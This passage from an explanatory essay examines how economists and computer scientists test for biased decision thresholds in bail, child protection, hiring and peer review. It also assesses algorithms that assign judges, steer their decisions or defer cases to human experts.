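The estimates did not have to change, but a gap of 22 points no longer implies that a judge would treat two otherwise identical people differently because of race. The researchers had partly anticipated this issue by weighting defendants so that the black and white groups matched on certain recorded features. The gap was then 23.8 points, so charges and criminal records do not explain it. This check cannot account for anything missing from the files.

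### What a gap at the margin still rules out

Peter Hull, a co-author of the New York study, discussed the disagreement over definitions in a separate 2021 paper. The New York study uses the same reasoning to defend the test. If a judge forecasts misconduct accurately, considers nothing else, and applies one risk threshold to everyone, then marginal defendants of both races must have a risk equal to that threshold. This remains true if one group is riskier on average or if the judge has poorer information about it. A difference in risk between marginal defendants of the two races therefore rules out accurate statistical discrimination as the sole explanation for a racial disparity.

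The gap could arise because the judge dislikes black defendants, holds false beliefs about them, or uses a threshold that depends on something correlated with race, and the gap alone does not show which. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull give the example of a judge who is harsher on people charged with possessing crack than powdered cocaine. If the form of the drug is correlated with race but does not predict misconduct, they count the resulting gap as indirect racial bias. Under the definition they attribute to Canay and colleagues, the judge is biased only if white and black defendants who are alike in everything else the judge sees face different thresholds.

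The narrower definition is better for deciding whether a judge responds to race itself. For bail, though, there is a good case for caring about the wider one. The law gives bail judges a narrow task, and a judge who jails crack defendants at a lower risk than other defendants departs from it, with most of the harm falling on black defendants. The case is weaker when the judge departs from the task for a humane reason, such as keeping parents with their children. It is weaker still at sentencing, where the law requires judges to consider more than future crime.

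## Evidence from other courts, child protection, hiring and peer review

Many institutions record their decisions but not what happened afterwards. A study of such an institution may find that it treats two groups differently, but it can't determine the level of risk at which the institution acts on members of each group.

### Judges who share a defendant's identity

*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), a study of Indian criminal courts, has this limitation. It tests whether judges are more likely to acquit defendants of their own gender, religion or caste. India has no juries, so the judge alone decides. The court records, from 2010 to 2018, do not give gender or religion, so the researchers inferred both from names with a neural network, which was right 97 percent of the time on a sample they checked by hand. Names are a poor guide to caste, so they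 recorded whether the judge and the defendant had the same last name. They had 5.7 million cases for the analysis of religion and 5.3 million for gender.

Each courtroom hears particular charges from particular police stations, and judges move between courtrooms every few months. Delays are long, so nobody can predict which judge will hear a case. The researchers compared defendants of the same religion who faced the same charge in the same court and month but had judges of different religions, and did the same for gender. Muslim defendants assigned to a Muslim judge should be as likely to be guilty as those assigned to a non-Muslim judge, so the comparison doesn't require a measure of guilt.

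On average, sharing an identity with the judge made no detectable difference to the chance of acquittal or the speed of the decision. The data rule out an advantage of more than 0.6 percentage points. Studies with similar designs elsewhere, mainly in the United States and Israel, have typically found effects of 5 to 20 points. Publication bias may explain some of this gap, because Ash and colleagues found signs that studies with null results are missing from the earlier literature.

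The working paper reports two exceptions. During Ramadan, sharing the judge's religion raised the chance of acquittal by about 2 percentage points, though this was only marginally significant. Judges also favoured defendants who shared their last name if it was rare, but such matches are too uncommon to affect the overall result much. In the summary of the 2025 published version, Ash and colleagues mention only the rare-name exception.

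The null result concerns only favouritism towards a judge's own group. Suppose every judge, Muslim or not, convicts Muslim defendants when the probability of guilt is at least 90 percent and other defendants only when it is at least 95 percent. Muslim defendants would then do equally badly before all judges, and the study would still produce a null result. Ash and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Anwar and Fang's comparison of police officers of different races has the same limitation.

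### Foster care for children at equal risk

Evidence from child protection in Michigan comes closer to measuring a threshold. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) compares black and white children at two decisions, using data on 206,570 calls and 244,576 investigations. Screeners on a state hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect deserves an investigation, and an investigator then decides whether the child should go into foster care. The outcome is whether a child who stays at home becomes the subject of another investigation within six months.

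Both assignments are quasi-random. The hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most cases to investigators in rotation. The researchers could therefore use the method of the New York bail study, which Peter Hull also co-wrote, to compare black and white children who would have had the same outcome at home. Missing outcomes are a much smaller problem than in bail, because only 3.4 percent of investigated children go into foster care.

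| Investigated children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of another investigation | 15.5 percent | 17.5 percent |
| Placed in foster care, among those who would be re-investigated | 13.4 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Placed in foster care, among those who would not | 2.9 percent | 2.1 percent |

Averaged over both kinds of children, investigators placed black children 1.7 percentage points more often than white children with the same outcome, a gap equal to half the overall placement rate. The gap stays between 1.2 and 2.1 points even under the most extreme assumptions about how the removed children would have fared at home.

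Screeners referred calls about black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children. This accounts for only 13 to 19 percent of the final gap in foster care, because few investigations end in placement. For every 100 calls about black children, screeners order 5 extra investigations, which lead to about 0.15 extra placements if 3 percent end in foster care, the rate for white children. The investigators' gap of 1.7 points in placement applies to all of the roughly 63 black children referred to them, which adds about 1.1 placements. These rough figures slightly overstate the total gap, which Baron and colleagues put at 1.1 points.

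A gap in placement rates between children with the same outcome isn't enough to show that thresholds differ, because a difference in average risk can also produce one, as in the New York simulation. In Michigan, however, white children have the higher average risk. Investigators who used race as an accurate clue to risk would therefore place white children more often, but Michigan's investigators place them less often.

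Baron and colleagues also fitted a model of investigators' decisions like the one for New York judges. From it, they attribute the gap mainly to racial preferences or inaccurate beliefs, and estimate that investigators assess risk about equally well in both groups. This is probably the best evidence of a group-dependent threshold outside bail and policing, although it depends on the form of the model and does not separate preferences from beliefs.

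The gap is largest among children who would have been re-investigated, which is what a lower threshold would produce when placement is rare. Among 1,000 investigated children of average risk, about 169 would be re-investigated. If investigators treated all 1,000 as they treat black children rather than as they treat white children, they would place about 10 more of the 169 and about 7 more of the other 831. Nearly 60 percent of the additional children placed would have been re-investigated, compared with 17 percent of investigated children in general.

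It is unclear whether a lower threshold harms black children. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved the schooling of children near the placement margin and reduced their later contact with the criminal justice system. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that investigators may place too few white children from high-risk homes in foster care. They estimate that lowering the placement rate for black children to match the rate for white children with the same risk would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent. That estimate does not count what parents lose when the state takes a child. The outcome measure is also imperfect, because if people report black families more readily, the study understates the racial gap in placement, as biased arrest records would in a bail study.

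Unlike Indian judges, Michigan investigators were more lenient towards families of their own race. Among children who would have been re-investigated, white investigators placed black children in foster care 8.4 percentage points more often than white children, while black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. Most investigators are white, so black children have the higher placement rate overall. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, also found higher placement rates nationwide for black children than for white children with the same potential for maltreatment.

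### Prejudice and imprecise impressions in hiring

Researchers who study hiring often send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and count the callbacks. Because the applicants do not exist, these experiments produce no data on job performance. Employers who call back one group less often may hold it to a higher standard or find its applications harder to judge.

In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around the second possibility. They sent 36,880 applications from invented college graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, and compared callbacks by race and gender.

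In their model, all groups are equally productive on average. An employer combines a subjective impression of each applicant with objective information, such as a certificate, that is equally informative for every group. The random error in the impression has variance *B* for the majority group and *B*/*π* for a minority group, where *π* is between 0 and 1, so a *π* of 0.5 doubles the variance. A sensible employer gives a noisier impression less weight and relies more on the average. Most applicants do not get a callback, so a strong applicant who is mistaken for an average one misses out. The same mechanism helped black defendants in New York, because defendants who seemed average were released.

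The model predicts larger gaps in jobs where hiring depends more on impressions, and the results fit this prediction. In management jobs, employers called back black men, black women, white women and Hispanic men 18 to 28 percent less often than white men with equivalent résumés. The gap for black men was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 percentage points in office and administrative jobs.

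The researchers also added credentials to some résumés at random. In jobs that leave little to the employer's judgement, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills by 3.7 points. Either would close a gap of about 2 points, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that leave more to judgement, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

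Prejudice could also produce these results. A manager who dislikes black applicants can act on that more easily when the criteria are vague, and may find it hard to justify rejecting someone who clearly meets a stated requirement. The researchers could not assign discretion to jobs at random, and management jobs differ from office jobs in many other ways. The experiment therefore makes imprecise impressions a plausible cause of the gap but does not rule out a higher standard.

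Martin and Marx (2022), in *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, offer a way to detect prejudice despite this problem. They show that if the average outcomes in an experiment meet certain simple conditions, the decision makers are prejudiced, whatever they learned about the individuals in each group. Differences in precision alone therefore cannot produce a positive result, but a negative result does not rule out prejudice. Martin and Marx demonstrate the test on two older hiring experiments, including one from 2004 in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with typically white and typically black names.

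### Borderline papers at a machine-learning conference

Peer review leaves a fuller record than hiring or bail, because a rejected paper can still appear elsewhere and attract readers. *Bias at the Borderline*, a July 2026 study by three computer scientists at New York University Abu Dhabi, uses this record to study ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers score each submission without being told who wrote it. If the scores do not settle the outcome, an official called an area chair decides.

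The study covers 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025. It treats 10,416 of them as borderline, meaning their average score was within half a standard deviation of the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. The acceptance rate ran from about 12 percent at the bottom of this band to 86 percent at the top, so not all of these were close calls.

The researchers divided the papers into two halves to see whether results would repeat. The table shows the percentage-point differences in acceptance rates between borderline papers with equal scores. A negative number means that area chairs accepted papers in the listed group less often than other papers. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

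| Group | First half | Second half | Preprint before the decision | No such preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author at a top-25 institution | −0.5 | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Authors from a non-WEIRD country | +0.7 | +0.2 | −2.6 | +1.8 |
| At least one author with a female name | +2.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Only the first row shows a consistent disadvantage. It arose almost entirely among papers already posted online as preprints, where an area chair could see the authors' names. Reviewers' scores for papers with and without a top-25 author hardly differed.

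A stricter check casts some doubt on the gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the institution labels within each year, 67 percent of the shuffles for the first half and 20 percent for the second produced a gap at least as large. Better evidence comes from the 2026 conference, whose data they collected only after settling on their method. The gap there was 2.8 points among 5,486 borderline papers, and only about 3 percent of shuffles produced one as large. The gap also depends on the definition of prestige, and nearly disappears if the top 10 institutions replace the top 25.

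Area chairs read the papers and the authors' replies, so they may have noticed differences in quality that the scores missed. The study therefore uses a version of Gaebler and Goel's robust test, which indicates a higher bar only if the group with the lower acceptance rate also does better afterwards. The researchers measured citations, two kinds of novelty, and how far a paper displaced earlier work in later citations. For rejected papers, they also recorded the prestige of the venue that eventually published them. Comparing three pairs of groups gave 12 tests on accepted papers and 15 on rejected ones.

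None of the 27 tests showed a higher bar for a group that area chairs accepted less often. Accepted papers without a top-25 author received 0.07 standard deviations fewer citations than other accepted papers with the same score. Among rejected papers, the shortfall was about 0.10. Accepted papers from non-WEIRD countries received more citations than other accepted papers, which an ordinary outcome test would count as discrimination, but area chairs had not accepted such papers less often. Ten of the tests, including both citation tests for gender, gave no usable margin of error, so the null result is less comprehensive than the number of tests suggests.

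### What rejected papers add, and what the null leaves open

Papers rejected from ICLR can still collect citations, so the selective labels problem largely disappears there. Researchers can therefore use both accepted and rejected papers to check whether area chairs demanded more from one group. If they did, that group's accepted papers should be unusually good, and its rejected papers should include some that deserved acceptance.

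The researchers traced only 70 percent of rejected papers to a later record, and under extreme assumptions about the rest, there could be a difference in either direction. Authors also revise rejected papers, and acceptance at ICLR itself draws attention, so a rejected paper's citations do not show how many it would have received if accepted. Comparing rejected papers only with one another reduces this problem, and adjusting for the extent of revision barely changed the results.

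The null result is compatible with statistical discrimination. Suppose area chairs accept any paper with at least a 30 percent chance of becoming influential. At a certain score, papers from top institutions have a 32 percent chance and others have a 28 percent chance. An area chair who knows where the authors work will accept the papers from top institutions and reject the others, using the same threshold for both. The weakest accepted papers in each group will then be equally promising, so later outcomes will show no sign of a higher bar. In the model of Valera and colleagues, the institution changes the estimated probability but not *θ*.

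Double-blind review is meant to prevent this kind of inference even when it is accurate. The gap was concentrated among papers with preprints, which suggests that area chairs were making the inference. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, and the study cannot show that any area chair saw one. Comparing citations may also hide a real difference in thresholds, because papers from well-known institutions tend to be cited more than equally good papers from elsewhere.

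### A higher bar for women in economics

A study of economics journals did find the pattern that a higher bar for women would produce. *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2020) examined editors' decisions to invite authors to revise and resubmit a paper, the usual step before acceptance. It measured each paper's citations, whether or not the journal accepted it. Papers by women received about 25 percent more citations than similar papers by men with the same referee assessments. Editors mostly followed the referees, so they invited fewer revisions from women than would have maximized citations.

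In the published summary, this shortfall is 1.7 percentage points for papers with female authors. In their 2019 working paper, which covers nearly 30,000 submissions to four journals, Card and colleagues report a shortfall of about 6 points for papers written only by women, whose invitation rate would rise from 12.3 to 18.5 percent without it. The two figures seem to describe different sets of papers. Most papers by women in the sample had male co-authors, and for a female economist's average paper, Card and colleagues estimate a rise of only 1.7 points, from 14.3 to 16.0 percent.

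Male and female referees gave women's papers similar assessments relative to men's. A study that only compared these two groups, as the Indian study did with judges, would therefore have found no bias. The citations suggest a standard that both groups share.

That standard could reflect stereotypes about women, but Card and colleagues also consider whether women's papers have features that attract citations but that referees undervalue. Among 1,719 published papers, those by women had more data analysis and less formal theory, and papers with more formal theory received fewer citations. Adjusting for such features reduced women's citation advantage from about 13 percent to 9 percent, but both estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. Women's citation advantage may also understate the quality of their papers. Economists surveyed by the researchers believed that women receive about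 6 percent fewer citations than men for work of the same quality.

Noise in the referees' assessments could produce part of the gap without any stereotype. Among all submissions, including those that editors rejected without review, papers by women received about 27 percent more citations than similar papers by men. Suppose women's papers average 60 citations and men's 50, and the best forecast for a paper is halfway between its group's average and the number of citations that corresponds to the referee's score. If the score corresponds to 80 citations, the forecast is 70 for a woman's paper and 65 for a man's. Referees who ignored gender would treat these two papers the same, and so would hold women to a higher bar in expected citations.

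According to *Bias at the Borderline*, an audit of 145 journals by Squazzoni and colleagues (2021) found no comparable gender penalty in how journals handled manuscripts. The two findings can both be right, because equal treatment of manuscripts can conceal a higher standard for one group if that group submits better work. In the economics journals, too, men and women had similar rates of invitations to revise before adjustment for their publication records. The difference appears when researchers compare how the papers did later.

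Unequal decision rates are just as hard to interpret. Fox and Paine (2019), in *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*, studied more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology and evolution. Papers with female first authors received slightly worse scores and were rejected more often after review, partly because men and women tended to have different roles as authors. The ICLR results are also inconclusive for women. The citation estimates for women's papers point towards a higher bar, at about 0.04 standard deviations for both accepted and rejected papers, but they come from tests without a usable margin of error.

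## Using the model to assign cases and shape algorithmic advice

Valera and colleagues built the 2018 model to choose which judge hears which case. Courts usually leave this to chance or a roster, so a defendant near the threshold may go home or to jail depending on who is on duty. Their program uses judges' thresholds to send each defendant to a judge who is likely to decide well, and is not meant to change how any judge decides.

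### Matching judges to defendants

In each round, the court has several cases and a larger pool of judges, each of whom can take one case. The program gives every pair of judge and defendant a weight, which is the defendant's risk minus *c*, the cost of a detention, if that judge would detain the defendant, and zero if the judge would release them. The program then chooses the assignment with the highest total weight.

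This example uses two of the invented judges from earlier, with *c* at 0.40. Adams detains white defendants at a risk of 0.40 and black defendants at 0.30. Clark's thresholds are 0.45 and 0.35.

| | Black defendant, risk 0.33 | White defendant, risk 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Detains, −0.07 | Detains, +0.02 |
| Clark | Releases, 0 | Releases, 0 |

If Adams hears the black defendant's case and Clark the white defendant's, the total is −0.07. If they swap cases, the total is +0.02, and both decide as a judge with a threshold of 0.40 for everyone would. Both judges hold black defendants to a threshold ten points lower, but under the second assignment this doesn't affect either defendant. Assigning the cases at random would give an average total of −0.025.

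With 60 judges and 20 cases, there are about 10³⁴ possible assignments, too many to check one by one. But finding the best one is a maximum weighted bipartite matching problem, which standard methods solve exactly and quickly.

### A limit on the gap between groups

The best assignment may still release one group much more often than the other. Valera and colleagues therefore add a version that limits the disparity with a parameter, *α*. The program first computes how many people in each group the best rule with equal release rates would release. The number of people the assigned judges release in each group must then differ from that figure by no more than *α* times the group's size.

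Suppose a round has 10 black and 10 white defendants, the fair rule would release 6 from each group, and *α* is 0.10. The judges may release between 5 and 7 from each group. If they release 5 black and 7 white defendants, the release rates differ by 20 percentage points, twice *α*. The paper's measure of disparity for the round is only 0.10, because it divides the difference in the number released by the total of 20 defendants. The measure is also 0.10 if judges release half of 12 black defendants and half of 8 white defendants, even though the release rates are equal.

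The limit makes harsh and lenient judges useful. If every judge used a threshold of exactly *c* for everyone, reassigning cases would change no decisions, so the program could not reduce a gap in release rates. To reduce it, the court needs some judges who release people above *c* or detain people below it. For 20 cases and an *α* of 0.10, the paper assumes that there are at least 40 judges and that, for each group, at least 18 have thresholds below *c* and at least 18 have thresholds at or above it.

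The limit also makes the matching harder to solve. The method the paper borrows guarantees only half of the best achievable total and may exceed the limits somewhat.

### Learning thresholds from decisions

Courts do not know their judges' thresholds, so the program has to learn them from the judges' decisions as cases come in. If a judge releases a white defendant with a risk of 0.25, the judge's threshold for white defendants must be above 0.25. If the judge then detains a white defendant with a risk of 0.60, the threshold is at most 0.60. Releasing another with a risk of 0.45 raises the lower bound, so the threshold must be between 0.45 and 0.60.

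This does not require knowing how any defendant behaved afterwards, so the bounds themselves avoid the selective labels problem. But they assume that the program estimates risk exactly as the judge does and that the judge is perfectly consistent. If a judge releases someone at a risk of 0.45 and later detains someone from the same group at 0.35, the lower bound is above the upper bound and no threshold fits both decisions. Decisions in New York were noisy, so this would probably happen often.

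The program also needs an assumption about any threshold that is still uncertain. Valera and colleagues prove that using a single best guess can lose benefit forever. Their example has one case per round and two judges, here called Davis and Evans. The program has the correct threshold for Davis, 0.20. Its best guess for Evans is 0.40, but his true threshold is 0. Defendants' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40. To simplify the arithmetic, the example unrealistically treats detention as harmless.

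The program expects Evans to release everyone, so it gives every case to Davis. Davis detains the riskier half, whose average risk is 0.30, for a benefit of 0.15 per case. Evans would have detained everyone, for a benefit of 0.20. The program therefore loses 0.05 per round, or 50 over 1,000 rounds. It never discovers the mistake because Evans never hears a case. In general, the loss is one-eighth of the best guess per round. If the best guess is 0, the paper uses a mirror-image example in which detention costs 1. (The loss there is one-eighth per round, although the paper's formula mistakenly gives zero.)

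The remedy is posterior sampling. The posterior is the probability distribution over a judge's possible thresholds, given his decisions so far. In each round, the program randomly draws a value for each threshold from this distribution and treats it as the true threshold. Suppose a defendant has a risk of 0.15, so Davis would release him. If the draw for Evans is 0.10, the program predicts that Evans will detain the defendant and sends Evans the case. Evans does detain him, so the upper bound on Evans's threshold falls to 0.15. From then on, the program can rely on Evans to detain people with risks between 0.15 and 0.20 whom Davis would release.

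Regret is the total loss compared with knowing the thresholds. It can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*, when the algorithm uses single best guesses of the thresholds. The paper proves that with posterior sampling, expected regret grows only in proportion to √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the number of rounds then roughly doubles the total loss, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

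This guarantee has little practical value for a court. It applies only when defendants' features take a limited number of values, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of possible assignments. For 60 judges and 20 cases, that square root is about 10¹⁷, so the bound is far above any loss that 1,000 rounds could produce. The proof also relies on draws from the exact posterior, but the paper's formula gives that posterior only if every threshold is equally likely at the start. The formula rescales the whole starting distribution to fit the remaining interval, whereas Bayes' rule would cut off the parts outside it. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from simulations.

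### Tests with invented judges

The first simulation used invented defendants and judges. It ran for 1,000 rounds of 20 decisions each, with a pool of 60 judges and *c* set to 0.50. The average probability of the outcome was 37.5 percent in one group and about 57 percent in the other. The judges chosen by the program produced more benefit and less disparity than judges chosen at random, even when the program had to estimate the thresholds. When it was given the thresholds, it performed almost as well as the best possible rule. Regret grew at about the predicted rate.

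Random assignment was an easy benchmark to beat here. Valera and colleagues drew the thresholds for one group from a distribution that favours extreme values, so about 40 percent of the judges had a threshold below 0.10 or above 0.90 for that group. Such a judge treats nearly everyone in the group alike, whatever their risk. A court gains less from choosing between judges who differ less, and in New York even the strictest fifth of judges released most defendants.

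The second simulation used real defendants from the COMPAS data for Broward County. The researchers used a quarter of the records to estimate risk and divided the rest into 197 rounds of 20 cases. The 60 judges were again simulated. In one version, every judge treated both races alike. In the other, half of the judges had thresholds that differed by race by a factor of 1.2, as described earlier.

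When no judge was biased, the program again did better than random assignment on both benefit and disparity, including when the researchers measured benefit by who actually reoffended. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the version with biased judges. It instead reports how often a round had no assignment that kept disparity below *α*. This happened less often when the judges' thresholds were more diverse, and the program could usually meet the limit even when half the judges were biased. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 30 unbiased judges were enough to hear all 20 cases.

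It is also unclear which group the biased judges harmed, because a decision of 1 means detention in the model but release in this experiment. With the labels as printed, the benefit formula would reward releasing people who reoffend, so one of the labels is probably a mistake.

### What a court gives up by steering cases

When a program assigns cases using the judges' thresholds, choosing the judge amounts to choosing the decision. Assigning the black defendant to Clark in effect released him. Random assignment protects defendants and prosecutors from this, because nobody can pick the judge to get a particular result. Under the program, whoever sets *c* and *α* would hold the real power. If the court trusts its risk estimates and agrees on *c*, it could apply the threshold directly, since sending the case to a judge first would add only a person's formal approval.

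Steering also leaves every judge's bias in place. Adams would still jail black defendants at a risk of 0.30 whenever the program had no better judge available. His bias might grow, because the program would send him fewer black defendants, and the New York judges who heard a larger share of cases with black defendants showed less disparate impact. The court would also be assigning cases partly by race, which would raise much the same constitutional problem as race-specific thresholds.

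The model also doesn't limit how many cases a judge hears over time. A judge with thresholds close to *c* could work in every round while a harsh colleague heard almost no cases. Researchers would also lose the quasi-random assignment that lets them compare judges. They couldn't tell whether a judge's released defendants behaved well because of the judge's decisions or because of the cases the program had assigned.

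### Reassigning child protection investigators

*Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a study of Michigan's child protection system, handles the last two problems much better. It simulates a replacement for the existing rotation, using 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators. An earlier version, *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024), mentions assigning judges to cases as a similar problem.

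The researchers allow for differences in how well investigators predict. They rank investigators by their mistakes, even though nobody knows how children in foster care would have fared at home. Suppose two investigators in the same office each handle 1,000 similar cases. One places 20 children in foster care and leaves 90 at home who later suffer maltreatment. The other places 30 and leaves 80 such children at home. Since the two caseloads contain the same number of children at risk, the second investigator, who missed 10 fewer of them, must have correctly placed 10 more. That equals the difference in their total placements, so both made the same number of unnecessary placements, although that number can't be calculated from the data.

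Some investigators were better with high-risk cases, defined in the study as the quarter with the highest predicted risk. But simply giving them more of those cases would punish them for their skill. In a survey, investigators said that on average they considered one high-risk case equivalent to about 3.6 low-risk ones, and those who received an above-average share of high-risk cases were more likely to quit. So the new system lets each investigator keep the usual mix of cases or trade. For example, an investigator who is good with high-risk cases might be allowed to give up four low-risk cases for each additional high-risk one.

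In the simulation, unnecessary placements fell by 13.9 percent, missed cases by 1.5 percent and total placements by 2.6 percent. If the agency knew every investigator's preferences, unnecessary placements would fall by 39 percent. A system that ignored preferences would leave 27 percent of investigators at least 10 percent worse off. Assignment within each risk category stays random, so the agency can keep measuring performance as long as every investigator receives some cases of both kinds.

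These gains are simulated, and they assume that investigators perform equally well when their mix of cases changes. The system also aims to reduce mistakes, not racial disparity. It could divide cases by the child's race instead of by risk, and send black children's cases to the investigators who judge them most accurately. But an agency that did so would face the same legal objection as a court would.

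### Advice adjusted to the judge's bias

A court that keeps random assignment could still change the advice a judge receives. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study an algorithm that learns how a particular judge reacts to recommendations and adjusts them to get the decision it considers best. Recommendations and decisions both run from 0 to 1, and higher values are more favourable to the defendant. In their main example, the judge turns a recommendation *n* into the decision

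*δn*^*γ* / (*δn*^*γ* + (1 − *n*)^*γ*)

Here *δ* is larger for groups the judge favours, and *γ* measures how sharply the judge responds to differences between recommendations. Suppose a loan officer has a *δ* of 1 and a *γ* of 0.5. If an applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying and the algorithm reports that figure, he acts as if the chance were 67 percent. The algorithm would have to report 94 percent for him to act as if the chance were 80 percent.

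The same method can offset a bias towards a group. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women, and the algorithm's target is a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman. It recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. The equivalent for Adams would be to report black defendants' risk as 0.10 lower than it is. He would then release a black defendant whose true risk is 0.35, because the reported risk would be 0.25. He would start detaining black defendants at a true risk of 0.40, the same threshold he uses for white defendants.

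Xu and Dean show that an algorithm can learn how a judge reacts to its advice while giving only honest recommendations, if it uses more information than the judge does. Two defendants may then look identical to the judge but receive different recommendations, and his decisions show how much weight he gives to the advice.

An algorithm can't steer a judge towards a decision that the judge refuses to consider. After a 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider risk scores, the scores recommended release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back towards its old level. The model also assumes that the judge has no useful information beyond what the algorithm uses. A minority of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed an algorithm, and steering them could remove good judgement along with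 bias.

Judges may also notice that the algorithm is adjusting its advice to offset their bias. Suppose a judge doubles the odds in favour of a certain group, so that an honest recommendation of 0.40 becomes a decision of 0.57. The algorithm responds by recommending 0.25, which brings the decision back to 0.40. Once the judge works this out, he quadruples the odds and gets 0.57 again, so the algorithm has to recommend 0.14. If this continues, nearly everyone in the group receives a recommendation close to 0, and the advice becomes useless. Xu and Dean prove that when each side anticipates the other, the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the true value. If the judge and the algorithm disagree strongly enough, the algorithm gives everyone the same recommendation.

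Secret steering is an ethical problem even when it works, because the judge remains publicly responsible for decisions that the algorithm's designer has in effect made. Xu and Dean call this "accountability laundering". A court could avoid the deception by telling judges about the adjustment, but the judges could then undo it.

### Whether people read the same score differently

Adjusting advice by group makes sense only if people respond to the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found signs of this among 554 Americans recruited online. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and predicted whether each would miss court or be re-arrested. A randomly chosen half also saw a risk score that did not use race. The score raised predictions 25.9 percent more strongly for black defendants than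 for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was black.

The participants in the online experiment were not judges, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone was jailed. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report more encouraging results from a trial with professionals. They randomized whether child protection supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score, across 4,752 referrals. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. This trial is better evidence about real agencies than the online experiment, though supervisors in one county may not respond as bail judges would.

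Any adjustment by race also needs accurate data on race. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that Michigan investigators recorded a different race than the family reported for 8 to 9 percent of black and white children. They also found that earlier discrimination in call screening affects recommendations designed to remove disparity in foster care.

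### Hiding group membership from the algorithm

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that leaving race or gender out of an algorithm can fail to make decisions fair when a person has the final say. Many designers try to make advice fair this way. It works if a computer makes the decision, because two people who differ only by group then get the same result.

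Suppose a judge believes that black defendants are 10 points riskier than white defendants with the same record, but the true difference is 2 points. An algorithm that ignores race gives the judge one average for both groups. The judge may correct his belief about the overall level of risk, but he learns nothing about the difference between the groups, so he still treats them as 10 points apart. If the algorithm gives a separate forecast for each group, the difference between the judge's estimates becomes

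*w* × 2 + (1 − *w*) × 10

where *w* is the weight he gives to the forecast instead of his earlier belief. With a *w* of one-half, the difference falls to 6 points, and with enough data behind the forecast it approaches 2. Including race would increase the gap if the algorithm decided alone, from 0 to 2 points, but it reduces the gap when this judge decides.

The argument concerns judges who hold false beliefs about risk. In the model of Valera and colleagues, all judges know the true risk, so hiding race from the algorithm would make no difference.

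Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people, who guessed how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. Some saw combined averages for men and women, and others saw separate ones. Women had scored higher, but participants who saw combined averages guessed on average that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

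The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and simple prejudice does not explain them. The main comparison weights the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom fewer women had four-year degrees. When men and women had the same mix of age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally. Showing separate averages raised the guesses for women, which made those guesses more accurate but widened the gap between men and women. Whether this is fairer depends on whether the aim is accuracy or equal treatment of similar people.

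### Systems that pass cases to biased experts

Some AI systems decide the easier cases themselves and send the rest to a person, an approach called learning to defer. If several people are available, the system must also choose among them, as a court does when it assigns judges. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a system to decide cases and to choose among experts with different biases. In tests on content moderation, the final decisions were more accurate and fairer with this system than with the alternatives. The biased experts were simulated, as in the judge experiments, but the system also did better than the alternatives on labels from real crowd workers.

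Later researchers built more demanding tests. *FiFAR* (2023) provides fraud detection data with simulated experts who vary in skill, consistency and unfairness towards a protected group. A system can learn not to send certain cases to an expert who handles them unfairly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds the workload limits that the judge-matching program lacks.

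All these methods become less reliable if the mix of cases people receive changes how they decide. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral systems send people a lopsided selection of cases. In one chest X-ray dataset, about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung, but systems that deferred a tenth of all cases deferred 38 to 48 percent of the collapsed-lung cases. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Those who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than people who saw a balanced set. They may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt their correct answers.

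The imbalance here was between kinds of image, not groups of people, and the participants were not experts. But a judge who received mostly high-risk defendants might similarly start releasing some of them because it felt wrong to jail everyone. The thresholds the program had learned under the old assignment would then be out of date. Valera and colleagues assume thresholds stay fixed, while *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change over time.
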